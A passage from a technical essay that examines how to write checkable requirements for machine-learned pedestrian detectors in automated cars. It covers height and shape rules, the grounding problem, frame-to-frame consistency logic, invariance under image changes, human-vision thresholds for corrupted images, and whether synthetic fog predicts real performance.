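Riders and people on ladders cause more trouble in practice, because their height can be measured in several ways. A painter on a ladder may be 1.80 metres tall with the top of their head 3.5 metres above the road. They meet the rule if "height" means the length of the body and fail it if "height" means the distance from the road to the highest point. If it means the height of the box around the object, the result depends on whether the labeller included the ladder. Body length makes the rule most reliable,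 but to measure it the software must first separate the person from the ladder or horse, which means recognising a person before it can apply the rule for recognising people.

A camera also measures height only indirectly. For an upright object, the usual estimate is

height = (height in pixels × distance) / focal length in pixels

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person who is 1.90 metres tall and 20 metres away is 95 pixels tall. If the software overestimates the distance as 26 metres, it calculates a height of 2.47 metres, and the person fails the 8-foot (2.44-metre) rule. A team that expects distance errors of up to 30 per cent would have to replace a 9-foot limit on true height with a limit of almost 3.6 metres on estimated height. That limit still excludes houses and tall lorries, but not most delivery vans.

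A tighter limit classifies more objects but is more likely to be wrong about a person. A false necessary condition requires the detector to reject a real pedestrian, while a false sufficient condition requires it to report one who isn't there, and the car may brake for nothing. Needless braking can also hurt people, but in most traffic a missed pedestrian is worse, so a team should set necessary conditions more cautiously than sufficient ones.

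### What "with high likelihood" does to a rule

Salay and Czarnecki say that an object that meets the sufficient condition is "with high likelihood" a pedestrian, and that one that reaches 8 feet is "with high likelihood" not one. They need the qualification because shop mannequins have two arms and two legs, and a few people are extremely tall. But their formal definitions require the conditions to hold for all inputs, so a single mannequin makes the sufficient condition false.

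If a rule has exceptions, violating it doesn't prove that an output is wrong. Suppose that, of a million objects above the height limit, ten are people on horseback. A detector reports nine of the ten as pedestrians, along with 90 of the other objects. All 99 reports violate the rule, but nine are right. Enforcing the rule would remove the 90 false alarms but also make the system miss nine people it had detected. The team could find the same 90 errors without losing those detections by using the rule only to select outputs for inspection.

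A specification can make the qualification exact by stating a probability, for instance that at least 99.9 per cent of objects that meet the sufficient condition are pedestrians. This figure depends on where the car drives, since a shopping street has more mannequins than a motorway. To show with 95 per cent confidence that exceptions are rarer than one in 1,000, a team would have to examine about 3,000 independent objects that meet the condition and find no exception. The rule then depends on a finite sample, much as a measured error rate does, and loses some of the advantage that Salay and Czarnecki claim for specifications over training sets.

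Alternatively, a rule can have a precondition that excludes the exceptions. "Every person who stands on the road surface is less than 9 feet tall from sole to crown" has no known counterexample. But the software has to establish that a person is standing on the road surface before it can use the rule.

### The grounding problem

To make a rule checkable by machine, engineers can write it in first-order logic, a formal language of objects, properties and relations. Salay and Czarnecki translate their sufficient condition as follows, where ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and":

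Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The formula is looser than the sentence it translates. It omits the standing posture, and Connected leaves out the head, so a headless mannequin with a spare head beside it would pass. Engineers can repair both omissions in a minute, but a larger difficulty remains when someone tries to apply the formula to an image:

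1. A tester has an image, which is an array of numbers, and wants to know whether it satisfies Ped1.
2. The formula contains Leg(l), so the tester must decide whether some group of pixels is a leg.
3. Legs look different in trousers, in skirts, in shadow and in mid-stride, and a railing or a chair can produce similar pixels. The tester therefore needs a definition of "leg".
4. If the definition is "a thigh, a knee, a shin and a foot, suitably connected", the tester now needs four more definitions, each as hard as the last.

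The logic of a rule for what counts as a pedestrian can be exact, but the rule explains a concept that nobody can fully specify in terms of other concepts that nobody can fully specify either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science, the problem of how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

This problem affects the height limit less. Lidar can measure distances and heights without any concept of a person, although the software still has to decide where one object ends and the next begins. Rules about physical quantities are therefore easier to ground in sensor data than rules about body parts, but they tend to exclude only objects very unlike pedestrians, such as buses and houses.

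Engineers could train a detector for each body part in the rule, such as "leg" and "head", but these detectors also make errors. If each finds its part 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all six detections succeed for only about 74 per cent of the people who meet the condition. The rule has no effect for the others. False part detections are worse, because the rule can then require the pedestrian detector to classify a tree as a pedestrian. The check can still be useful if the part detectors and the pedestrian detector fail on different images, but it then compares one learned component with others.

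### Representations closer to the image

Salay and Czarnecki reply that a specification need not use logical symbols. A wire-frame figure with joints captures the same idea as Ped1, and software can try to fit it to an image. They point to the Deformable Part Model, which researchers had already used to detect pedestrians. It combines a template for the whole figure with templates for parts, each of which has a preferred position. The software scores how well the templates match the image and subtracts a penalty for parts that are out of place. For example, if the threshold is 2.0, an object whose matches add up to 3.5 and whose penalties add up to 0.8 scores 2.7 and counts as a pedestrian.

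Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that a Deformable Part Model is partly trained on examples, but they accept it as a specification because people can interpret it. They argue that any specification language should let a specification cover a large and possibly infinite set of cases, give it a formally defined meaning, let a person grasp the limits of the set, and let software reason about it automatically. A Deformable Part Model clearly has a formal meaning, but it is doubtful that a person can grasp its limits. An engineer can see that the skeleton resembles a person, but cannot easily tell which images will score 2.1 and which will score 1.9. Part of the definition is still learned, though that part is smaller and easier to inspect.

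Vision-language models offer a newer way to ground words. Developers train these models, such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021), on captioned images so that an image and a text with related content receive similar vectors (lists of numbers). An engineer could define Leg(r) to hold for an image region r if its vector is closer to that of "a person's leg" than to those of "a chair leg" and "a railing". The engineer can then check Ped1 without labelling any legs. But this test is not guaranteed to be correct, because its result depends on the choice of comparison phrases, and the model learned "leg" from captions written without road safety in mind.

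### Benchmarks for the concept

Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025) note in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit components that learn from data. Some requirements engineers start instead from how people use a word. In the position paper *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (2019), Rahimi, Guo and colleagues propose a widely accepted benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" that a team could use to look for gaps in a data set or a trained model.

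*A multi-level semantic web* (Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues, 2021) describes such a benchmark. The researchers collected words that occur close to "pedestrian" in Google's digitised books, added related words from online dictionaries, and kept those with the most similar usage. They then extracted short statements containing these words, such as "bus hit wheelchair", from about 1.3 million tweets. The resulting network has 78 terms and 339 relations. Barzamini and colleagues ask whether a person who rides, carries or stands on a bike is a pedestrian. A network of this kind cannot answer that question, because it records only that people mention the words together.

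An entry such as "a pedestrian may have a wheelchair" means that at least one pedestrian has a wheelchair. It is neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition for being a pedestrian. It refutes any proposed necessary condition that would exclude wheelchair users, and a team can use it to decide what to look for in its data. It does not show whether a particular object is a pedestrian, since a wheelchair may be empty.

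The team tested the wheelchair entry with the object detector YOLOv5. The original training images contained no wheelchairs, so the team added 608 images of people in wheelchairs, retrained the detector, and tested it on 106 new images. Recall, the share of people found, rose from 0.872 to 0.943. Some of this gain may come from learning where to draw the box, because the correct box in this test enclosed both the person and the wheelchair, while the original detector had learned to box only the person. The team also ran a version with separate boxes for the person and the wheelchair, but two rows of the published results appear to be swapped. If they are, recall for the person alone rose only from 0.935 to 0.957, which suggests that the original detector already found most people in wheelchairs.

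Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, also derived rules from pictures. They object to the definition of a pedestrian in WordNet, a lexical database, as a "person who travels by foot", because it excludes wheelchair users. Their own method is too inclusive, because it counts everything that scene-description software labelled "person", "woman", "boy" and so on as a potential pedestrian. From 52,010 images, it produced rules such as "pedestrian carrying umbrella", but also "pedestrian riding horse" and "pedestrian riding motorcycle". A team that adopted both the horse rule and an 8-foot limit measured from the road would have contradictory rules for many riders.

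The rules seem more useful as a guide to collecting data. The researchers added 2,797 images of cases missing from CityPersons, a data set of street scenes. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections, then rose on test images from 0.57 to 0.71 for one detector and from 0.38 to 0.60 for another. Almost half of the test images came from the same collections as the added images, which gave the retrained detectors an advantage. A fairer comparison is with images added at random, and the paper reports that images chosen using the rules helped more.

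*CADE* (Barzamini and Rahimi, 2022) builds a benchmark automatically from encyclopedias and web pages. Three driving data sets missed 48 per cent of its pedestrian topics, including the branch on people with walking disabilities. That gap matters, but the percentage is hard to interpret because some topics have nothing to do with pedestrians. One contains "stochastic", "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion", which are terms from the mathematics of random walks, but the paper interprets it as people who walk randomly. Another contains "Pulitzer", "novel" and "reading", and the paper interprets it as distracted walkers. The paper's evaluation found about 75 per cent of the generated topics relevant, so a person has to edit such a list before it can serve as a requirement.

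### Distributions, outlines and context

Some knowledge about pedestrians applies to groups but reveals little about individuals. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a known probability distribution of heights. Suppose that pedestrians in a city average 1.70 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, and that a detector's reports of 400 different people average 1.74 metres. The mean of 400 independent heights should usually fall within 1 centimetre of 1.70 metres, because two standard errors are 2 × 0.10 / √400 = 0.01 metres. A difference of 4 centimetres means something is wrong. The software may overestimate distances, or the detector may miss children. The test does not identify the cause or show that any single output is an error. It is also invalid if the 400 reports are repeated sightings of a few people.

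An outline rule is the necessary condition that every image of a pedestrian must fit inside a given outline. The outline must have a formal definition so that software can test the fit. A standing adult is roughly two fifths as wide as they are tall. An outline with these proportions would exclude parked cars, but it would also exclude a fallen person lying across the lane. If the team widens the outline to admit fallen people, wheelchair users and parents with prams, many cars fit as well.

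Contextual rules use an object's surroundings. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian must be within X metres of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. To apply such a rule, software must first place the image in a wider description of the scene that includes the positions of the road and buildings. Errors in that description then cause errors when the software applies the rule.

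The value of X depends on how far ahead the car plans. A child who runs at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in three seconds, so a car that needs three seconds to react and stop cannot ignore children closer than that. The shop-window rule also excludes a real person, such as a window dresser working among the mannequins, but this is harmless because the car will not hit them there. Under such rules, "pedestrian" means a person who could matter to the car rather than anyone on foot. This definition is closer to what the planner needs, but whether someone meets it depends on the car's speed and route as well as on the image.

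### Rules across frames

A camera in a car delivers a sequence of images, and people do not vanish or turn into bicycles from one frame to the next. Engineers can write this down in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli introduced it for reasoning about programs in 1977. A simple consistency rule for a pedestrian detector, in a notation simplified for illustration, is:

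□ ∀p ( Ped(p) ∧ conf(p) ≥ 0.8 ∧ Inner(p) ⇒ ○ ∃q ( Ped(q) ∧ IoU(p, q) ≥ 0.3 ) )

Under this rule, whenever the detector confidently reports a pedestrian away from the edge of the image, it must report one in nearly the same place in the next frame. □ means "in every frame", ∀p means "for every reported object p", and ○ means "in the next frame". Ped(p) holds if the detector labels p a pedestrian, and conf(p) is the detector's confidence. Inner(p) holds if the box around p is not at the edge of the image, where people may leave the view. IoU(p, q) is the area shared by the boxes around p and q, divided by the total area they cover.

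Suppose a detector produces these outputs for one person, in boxes with the same top and bottom edges:

| Frame | Label | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | 0.91 | 400 and 440 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.88 | 410 and 450 |
| 3 | Bicycle | 0.62 | 420 and 460 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.85 | 430 and 470 |

From frame 1 to frame 2, the boxes share a width of 30 pixels and together cover 50, so IoU is 0.6 and the outputs comply. From frame 2 to frame 3, the outputs violate the rule because frame 2 contains a confidently detected pedestrian and frame 3 contains none. Finding this error requires no labeled images. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) also stress that their Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) permits some basic checks without correct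 answers for comparison. They consider the usual frame-by-frame evaluation inadequate for a component that works inside a vehicle.

The simple rule above also has exceptions, because a person who walks behind a van disappears from the image. Engineers can add a spatial condition that suspends the rule when another object's box covers the place where the person should be. STPL has operators for space as well as time. An older language, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), also has spatial extensions. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks TQTL rules while a perception system runs. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) adapts regular expressions, a notation for search patterns in text, to sequences of perception data.

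How much computation a check takes depends on the rule. With 20 objects in each frame, the example takes at most 400 comparisons for each pair of neighbouring frames, or about 14 million for an hour of video at ten frames a second, which a computer can do easily. More deeply nested rules can take far more. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore identify a part of STPL for which the time to check a recording grows only polynomially.

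Consistency rules exclude many wrong outputs but cannot establish which of the consistent outputs is true. For one person who stays in view for four frames, a detector can produce 16 sequences of "yes" and "no". If every "yes" must be followed by another, five sequences remain: "no" throughout, "yes" throughout, and the three in which "no" changes to "yes" once. A further rule that people do not appear from nowhere in the middle of an open road leaves only two, and one of these misses the person in every frame.

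## Which changes to an image must leave the output unchanged?

Consistency rules compare a detector's outputs for neighbouring frames of a recording. Engineers can also make the second image by shifting, dimming or blurring the first, and state what should happen to the output. Such a rule needs no definition of a pedestrian and no labelled images. It is hard to decide how large a change the rule should cover, because a large enough change also changes the correct output.

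### Invariance and equivariance

Let F be the perception component, x an image, and g a function that changes images, such as one that moves everything one pixel to the right. F is invariant under g if

F(g(x)) = F(x) for every image x

F is equivariant under g if a given change to the image produces a given change g′ in the output:

F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) for every image x

Salay and Czarnecki give the one-pixel shift as an example of an invariance for the yes/no classifier. An image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after everything in it moves by one pixel.

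A detector that draws boxes needs both kinds of rule. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) states a separate rule for each part of the output. When the content of the image shifts, each box must shift by the same amount and keep its size and class label. No detection may appear or disappear. If a box is 40 pixels wide and its left edge is at pixel 400, shifting the content 25 pixels to the right must move the left edge to 425 and leave the width at 40. Mirroring an image 1,920 pixels wide must instead move the left edge to 1,920 − 400 − 40 = 1,480.

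Which changes must leave the output unchanged depends on the task. Changing an image's colours should not affect a pedestrian detector, but it can turn a red traffic light green. Mirroring an image does not affect whether it shows a pedestrian, but it reverses the arrow on a road sign.

When an invariance holds, each label also applies to other images. Suppose the ten images of the toy world form five mirrored pairs. Only 2^5 = 32 of the 1,024 yes/no functions give the same answer for both images in every pair. If the six labelled images include at least one from each pair, only one of these 32 functions fits the labels. If the six images make up three complete pairs, four fit. Without the invariance, 16 functions fit the labels in either case.

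### Why an exact invariance rules out every useful detector

A detector that outputs "no" for every image satisfies every invariance, because F(g(x)) and F(x) are both "no" whatever g does. A box-drawing detector that never reports anything also satisfies every shift equivariance, since shifting an empty list of boxes gives an empty list. Invariances alone therefore cannot show that a detector ever finds anyone, so they need to be combined with labels or a sufficient condition.

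Exact invariance also causes trouble when g is applied repeatedly. Suppose F is invariant under the one-pixel shift, and the shift fills the empty column on the left with black. The rule holds for every image, so it also holds for the shifted image:

F(g(g(x))) = F(g(x)) = F(x)

After n shifts, F must still give the answer it gave for x. After 1,920 shifts, the pedestrian and everything else have left the frame and the image is entirely black. F must therefore give the same answer for every image x as it gives for a black image.

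Suppose each dimming step multiplies every brightness value by 0.99 and rounds down to a whole number. Each value above zero then falls by at least 1, so any image is black after at most 255 steps. A yes/no detector that is exactly invariant under this dimming, or under the one-pixel shift, must give the same output for every image.

Under a literal reading of the 2018 definition, g in the definition's own example cannot represent a real camera turning slightly. The turn would bring new scenery into view instead of a black column, so the new image would depend on more than the old image, and g would not be a function of x.

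Limiting the size of the change, for example to 20 pixels, solves this only if the team also defines which images count as originals, such as unaltered camera images. If every image counts, the engineer can shift an already shifted image again, and 96 shifts of 20 pixels move everything out of the frame. Alternatively, the team can require the output to stay the same only when a precondition holds, for example that the whole pedestrian is inside the frame both before and after the shift. Dimming, blur and fog have no such clear boundary, so for these the team needs a measure of how much of the scene a person can still see.

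### Changes that nobody can see

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed using human vision to set the limit on which image changes must leave the output unchanged. They separated changes that people cannot see from visible changes that do not stop people recognising the object. An invisible change must leave the output the same, because nobody could give a reason for a different answer. For a visible change, the engineer has to argue separately that the output should stay the same.

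To find the range of invisible changes, researchers added increasing random noise to a street image until the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), an image-quality formula, classed the noise as visible. They then ran the object detector YOLOv4 on the image without noise and with an amount below that threshold. With the noise, the detector mislabelled a sign as a traffic light but found a car it had previously missed. If invisible noise must leave the output unchanged, at least one of two differing outputs is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

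This demonstration used a single image, and its numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state the brightness scale. The upper limit for invisible noise is a variance of 0.067. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is a standard deviation of about 66 out of 255 grey levels, which anyone would notice. If it runs from 0 to 255, rounding to whole grey levels would remove nearly all of the noise.

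### A measure of visible change

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest answer to how large a change should leave the output unchanged. Its principle is that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the component's decision either. Testing this requires a common scale for different kinds of change. The image-editing software's settings do not work as a scale, because the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark image and wash it out in a bright one.

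They use a second image-quality formula, visual information fidelity (VIF), which compares a changed image x′ with its original x. It gives 1 for perfect quality, values towards 0 as information is lost, and values above 1 if the change improves the image. The visual change Δv is

- 0 if VSNR classes the change as invisible or VIF exceeds 1
- 1 − VIF otherwise.

A frosted image with a VIF of 0.16, for example, has a visual change of 0.84.

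VIF applies only to changes that behave locally like a loss of signal plus added noise, such as blur, dimming and reduced contrast. It does not work for shifts and rotations, so those still need a geometric limit. VIF is also calculated over the whole image. A pedestrian in a 40 by 95 pixel box fills less than 0.2 per cent of a 1920 by 1080 image, so a patch of frost could hide the pedestrian completely while Δv stays close to 0. This matters less for photographs in which one object fills much of the frame.

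The team started with 50 image transformations from two software collections. Using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of computer vision hazards, they narrowed these to 45 that could cause harm. Of those, 31 could be varied continuously. The experiments used eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and changes to the red, green and blue values.

### Two requirements with a human limit

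The 2022 paper defines two requirements. Correctness-preservation compares the component's performance m, such as the share of correct answers, on changed images and on originals:

m(F; Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(F; originals)

Prediction-preservation compares the component's answers with each other and so needs no labels. The similarity s is the share of changed images that receive the same answer as their originals:

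s(F; Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(F; Δv ≤ ε)

The right-hand side is the similarity for images that have hardly changed. Comparing the originals with themselves would always give 1, which a component might not reach on any changed images. The thresholds t_c and t_p are the amounts of change people tolerate before they make more mistakes or change their answers, respectively.

To estimate them, the researchers recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image. The researchers collected 40,000 answers on changed images and 40,000 on originals for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They grouped the images by Δv and used a statistical test to find the value at which people began to do significantly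 worse. They repeated the experiment for four of the changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

| Change | ImageNet: t_c | ImageNet: t_p | CIFAR-10: t_c | CIFAR-10: t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
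| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet photographs, accuracy must therefore not fall for changes up to 0.84, and the share of preserved answers must not fall for changes up to 0.91. People tolerated far more frost on large photographs than on tiny ones, so a team cannot assume these thresholds hold for its own camera. Hu and colleagues also restrict the thresholds to images from the same distribution. Within ImageNet, the thresholds were fairly stable, since two random subsets with 60 per cent of the images gave curves similar to those for the full set.

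The second decimal place looks too precise. The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness, but its table gives 0.87 for both. The method also treats a change as tolerated until the test detects a decline. Because a smaller experiment is less able to detect one, a team that recruited fewer people could end up with a wider "human-tolerated" range and therefore a stricter requirement. Finally, no participant saw two versions of the same image, so the figures on whether people keep their answers compare different people and mix the effect of the change with ordinary disagreement.

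### What an average requirement would prove

Both requirements concern averages over a distribution of images, whereas the 2018 definition concerns every image. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 9,900 of 10,000 original images. When frost is added to the images, it misses 60 of the pedestrians it had found but finds 60 it had missed. Its accuracy has not changed, so it meets correctness-preservation, although 120 images violate the invariance. Prediction-preservation is more sensitive because it measures the share of answers that stay the same, here 98.8 per cent. The detector still passes if that share is no higher for barely changed images.

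If a team could prove the rule for every image, within suitable limits, each correct detection would guarantee a correct detection in all permitted variants of that image. No finite number of tests can prove the rule, although a single counterexample refutes it. The 2020 paper notes that proving it would require formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof about the model.

Tests can support an average requirement with a stated confidence, but the result does not apply to any particular image. If people in dark coats make up 1 per cent of the images and the detector misses all of them in frost, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and better results on other images may offset the drop. The average also depends on how often each degree of frost occurs. Hu and colleagues sampled the settings of each transformation uniformly and acknowledge that this may not suit every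 application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

Neither requirement excludes the detector that always outputs "no". Its answers never change, and its accuracy is the same on both sets as long as the share of images with pedestrians is the same. In the paper's example, a classifier that is right on one of three original images and two of six brightened ones meets correctness-preservation with an accuracy of 33 per cent.

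### Thirteen classifiers

Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained image classifiers on the car task. They drew 200 batches of 50 original images, changed each image by a random amount within the human-tolerated range, and compared the results. No classifier met either requirement with 95 per cent confidence.

That result is weaker than it sounds. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, and the estimated standard deviation of the difference was 0.61 points. To pass, it needed a difference at least 1.645 standard deviations on the safe side of zero, which here meant being about one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals. It was already right on 99.5 per cent of the originals, so it could have gained at most 0.5 points and could not have passed.

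The measured declines are better evidence. In the published results, every classifier lost some accuracy under every change. The losses look small because the task was easy, but frost more than doubled ResNet50's error rate, from 0.43 to 0.93 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a classifier called RLAT fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed. In prediction-preservation, several ImageNet classifiers slightly exceeded the requirement, but not by enough to pass with confidence.

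The paper also claims that its requirements reveal weaknesses that older benchmarks miss. For example, one classifier ranked first of six for accuracy under Gaussian noise but fifth for prediction-preservation. However, the best and worst of the six differ by only 0.13 percentage points, and the standard deviation for ResNet50 is 0.45, so chance could easily explain the order. Another example is RLAT, which the older benchmark ranks first under JPEG compression. The paper's text places it at the bottom under the new requirements, but in the results table it ranks fifth of seven for correctness-preservation and first for prediction-preservation. The larger differences on CIFAR-10 are more convincing.

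### The whole range of change

A threshold makes a requirement easy to check but discards what happens on either side of it. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured accuracy over the whole range of Δv from 0 to 1. They used 14 kinds of change, 16 categories of object and 7,718 participants. For each kind of change they drew one curve of accuracy against Δv for people and one for each of 21 networks, and calculated

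human-relative index = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

The index is 1 if the network is at least as accurate as people at every degree of change. If the area under the human curve is 0.8, and 0.2 of that area lies above the network's curve, the index is 0.75. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.52 for frost.

No network reached 1 for accuracy, and the largest gaps were for blur. For Gaussian noise, the three best networks were less accurate than people over most of the range but more accurate above a Δv of about 0.85, where people can hardly recognise anything. Those three also gave more consistent answers than people at every degree of noise. This may be partly because the experiment again compared the answers of different people, who may disagree about the same image, whereas a single network tends to give the same answer for two nearly identical images.

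People reacted in much the same way to four kinds of random noise, but when the noise was strong, most networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. A team can therefore reuse one human experiment for all four kinds but has to test the network on each.

### From classifiers to detectors

A car needs a detector that locates pedestrians, and the experiments above only asked what an image showed. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split object detection into locating an object and classifying it once located. For precision, the share of reports that are correct, the two parts multiply:

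precision of detection = precision of location × precision of classification for located objects

*Reliability Requirements*, an online supplement to that work, proves that a detector that meets the requirement for each part also meets the requirement for the whole task. If neither factor falls, their product cannot fall. The range of change permitted for the whole task is the smaller of the two parts' ranges.

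A detector can meet the overall requirement without meeting both the location and classification requirements. Suppose it scores 0.90 for location and 0.95 for classification on the original images, a product of 0.855, and 0.92 and 0.94 with frost added, a product of 0.865. The overall score rises even though classification gets worse, so separate figures are more informative. Hu and colleagues compare two person detectors with the same average precision of 0.39. The first met the location requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the classification requirement to a degree of 0.84, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. If only the box affects braking, a team would choose the second for its higher location score.

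The abstract in the ESEC/FSE 2023 conference programme reports new reliability gaps in 13 widely used object detectors. According to the supplement's *Human Experiment* page, the human experiments behind the requirements covered only two changes, artificial frost and brightness. This line of work gives no human-tolerated range for pedestrians in rain, fog or darkness recorded by a car's camera.

### Metamorphic testing and fixed benchmarks

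Metamorphic testing, which checks relations between a program's outputs, is older than machine-learned perception. Software engineers use it when they do not know the correct output. A tester may not know the sine of 1.1 but can check that a sine program gives the same value for 1.1 and π − 1.1. For a perception component, applying eight changes at five strengths each to 10,000 unlabelled images gives 400,000 comparisons.

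Two projects from 2018 made the method well known in automated driving. DeepTest altered road images with blur, brightness changes, shifts, fog and rain, and checked whether neural networks still produced a similar steering angle. Requiring identical angles would have been too strict because steering angle is continuous, so DeepTest allowed a deviation linked to the network's average error on the original images. DeepRoad used a generative network, which learns to produce realistic images, to turn dry scenes into snowy and rainy ones. Both projects exposed many inconsistent outputs, but their engineers had to choose how much to change the images and how much deviation to allow. The human experiments address the first choice.

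Robustness benchmarks instead offer a fixed set of altered images with known labels. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and brightness changes, each at five preset strengths. *Object Detection Quality* describes similar sets that ImageNet-C inspired for object detection: PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscape-C, which uses street scenes. Fixed sets make results comparable between laboratories, but the preset strengths leave gaps. Shen and colleagues divided the range of Δv into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it held at least 20 images. For nine kinds of change, ImageNet-C covered between 33 and 59 per cent of the range. For Gaussian noise, it had almost no images with a Δv below 0.5, so light noise hardly affected the score.

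### Does synthetic weather predict real performance?

All of the human-based thresholds are derived from artificial changes to images, so they are useful for specifications only if a detector that tolerates artificial frost or fog also tolerates real frost or fog.

A common way to add fog uses the Koschmieder model, which *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) names as the basis of Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear street images with added fog. The model calculates each pixel as

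foggy value = clear value × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, a pedestrian at 40 metres has t = 0.30. If the pedestrian's clothing has a brightness of 60 and the background just behind it has a brightness of 140, the difference of 80 shrinks to 24. At 80 metres it shrinks to 7.

This reproduces the loss of contrast in even fog by day, but not glowing rings around headlamps, droplets on the lens or people with their hoods up. Rain also puts reflections on the road. Night is even harder to imitate, because a darkened daytime image has no lit headlamps or street lamps. Night may also matter most, because *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found a vehicle detector's output less stable at night than in clear, foggy or rainy scenes. The detector found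 fewer vehicles in rain than in fog.

Indirect evidence suggests that synthetic fog resembles real fog in ways that affect a network's performance. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), a study of detecting drones, cites earlier research in which training on synthetic fog helped networks to interpret foggy driving scenes. But images can be realistic enough for training without giving an accurate error rate in testing. A team needs an accurate error rate to decide whether to accept a detector for use in fog. Accuracy matters less for choosing the better of two detectors, because a synthetic test can rank them correctly even if it underestimates both error rates.

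Real test sets are often too small to check the accuracy of a synthetic test. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes Foggy Driving as a set of 101 real images. If a detector succeeds on 71 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 61 to 79 per cent. A synthetic test could be wrong by eight percentage points and still give a rate within that interval.

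Invariance is also hard to test with real weather. The ACDC data set pairs driving images taken in bad conditions with images of the same places in good ones, but different people and cars are in the street each time. The correct outputs therefore differ, so a tester can't just check whether the two outputs are equal. The main advantage of synthetic changes is that they keep everything else in the image the same. For now, synthetic tests provide good evidence when they expose failures that engineers can confirm on real images, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a detector is safe in real fog.

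### Is human performance the right bar?

Automated driving replaces a human driver, so people will reasonably expect a car to see what they would have seen. The 2023 slides on *DecompoVision* take this principle from the psychologist Chaz Firestone. Human performance also has technical advantages as a standard. A detector can in principle find whatever a person can still recognise, as with images taken in the dark, and the resulting threshold doesn't depend on how the component was built. Measuring the threshold also takes fairly little effort. In the 2022 experiment, each kind of change needed 5,000 answers on changed images, or about 17 minutes of total viewing time.

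Hu and colleagues expect the objection that people are too hard to match. They reply that a fair comparison should keep the requirement, and that training on images from the whole tolerated range might let a component meet it. Their results do not settle whether such training would work.

A more serious objection is that the experiments measure the wrong human ability. Online workers saw still photographs for a fifth of a second and decided whether they showed a car. A driver watches a moving scene for seconds, knows where pedestrians tend to appear, and slows down when unsure. The time limit is meant to make the comparison with a network fair, but it sets the human standard below what an attentive driver achieves. A team could correct much of this by showing people short video clips from its own camera and asking about pedestrians.

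The human standard can also be too low. The best networks already outperform people in heavy noise, and lidar does not depend on daylight. Human drivers often fail to see pedestrians at night, so a requirement that applies only where people can see would allow the detector to miss them too, much as a daylight-only assumption does. The human standard is hard to dispute for changes that nobody can see, but for visible changes it works better as a minimum, with a separate requirement for the dark based on the car's stopping distance.

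## Which conditions must the data cover, and how is coverage counted?

A domain coverage requirement states which conditions a data set must include, in which combinations and in what amount. Teams also need these requirements because dimming, blurring or shifting existing images cannot turn a photograph of a standing adult into one of a wheelchair user on an unlit road. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven factors that make the output of learned perception uncertain, including how well the situations in the training and test data cover the ODD. If a condition is missing from the training data, the detector may handle it badly, and testing will not reveal the problem if the test data lack that condition too.

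### Dividing the domain into classes

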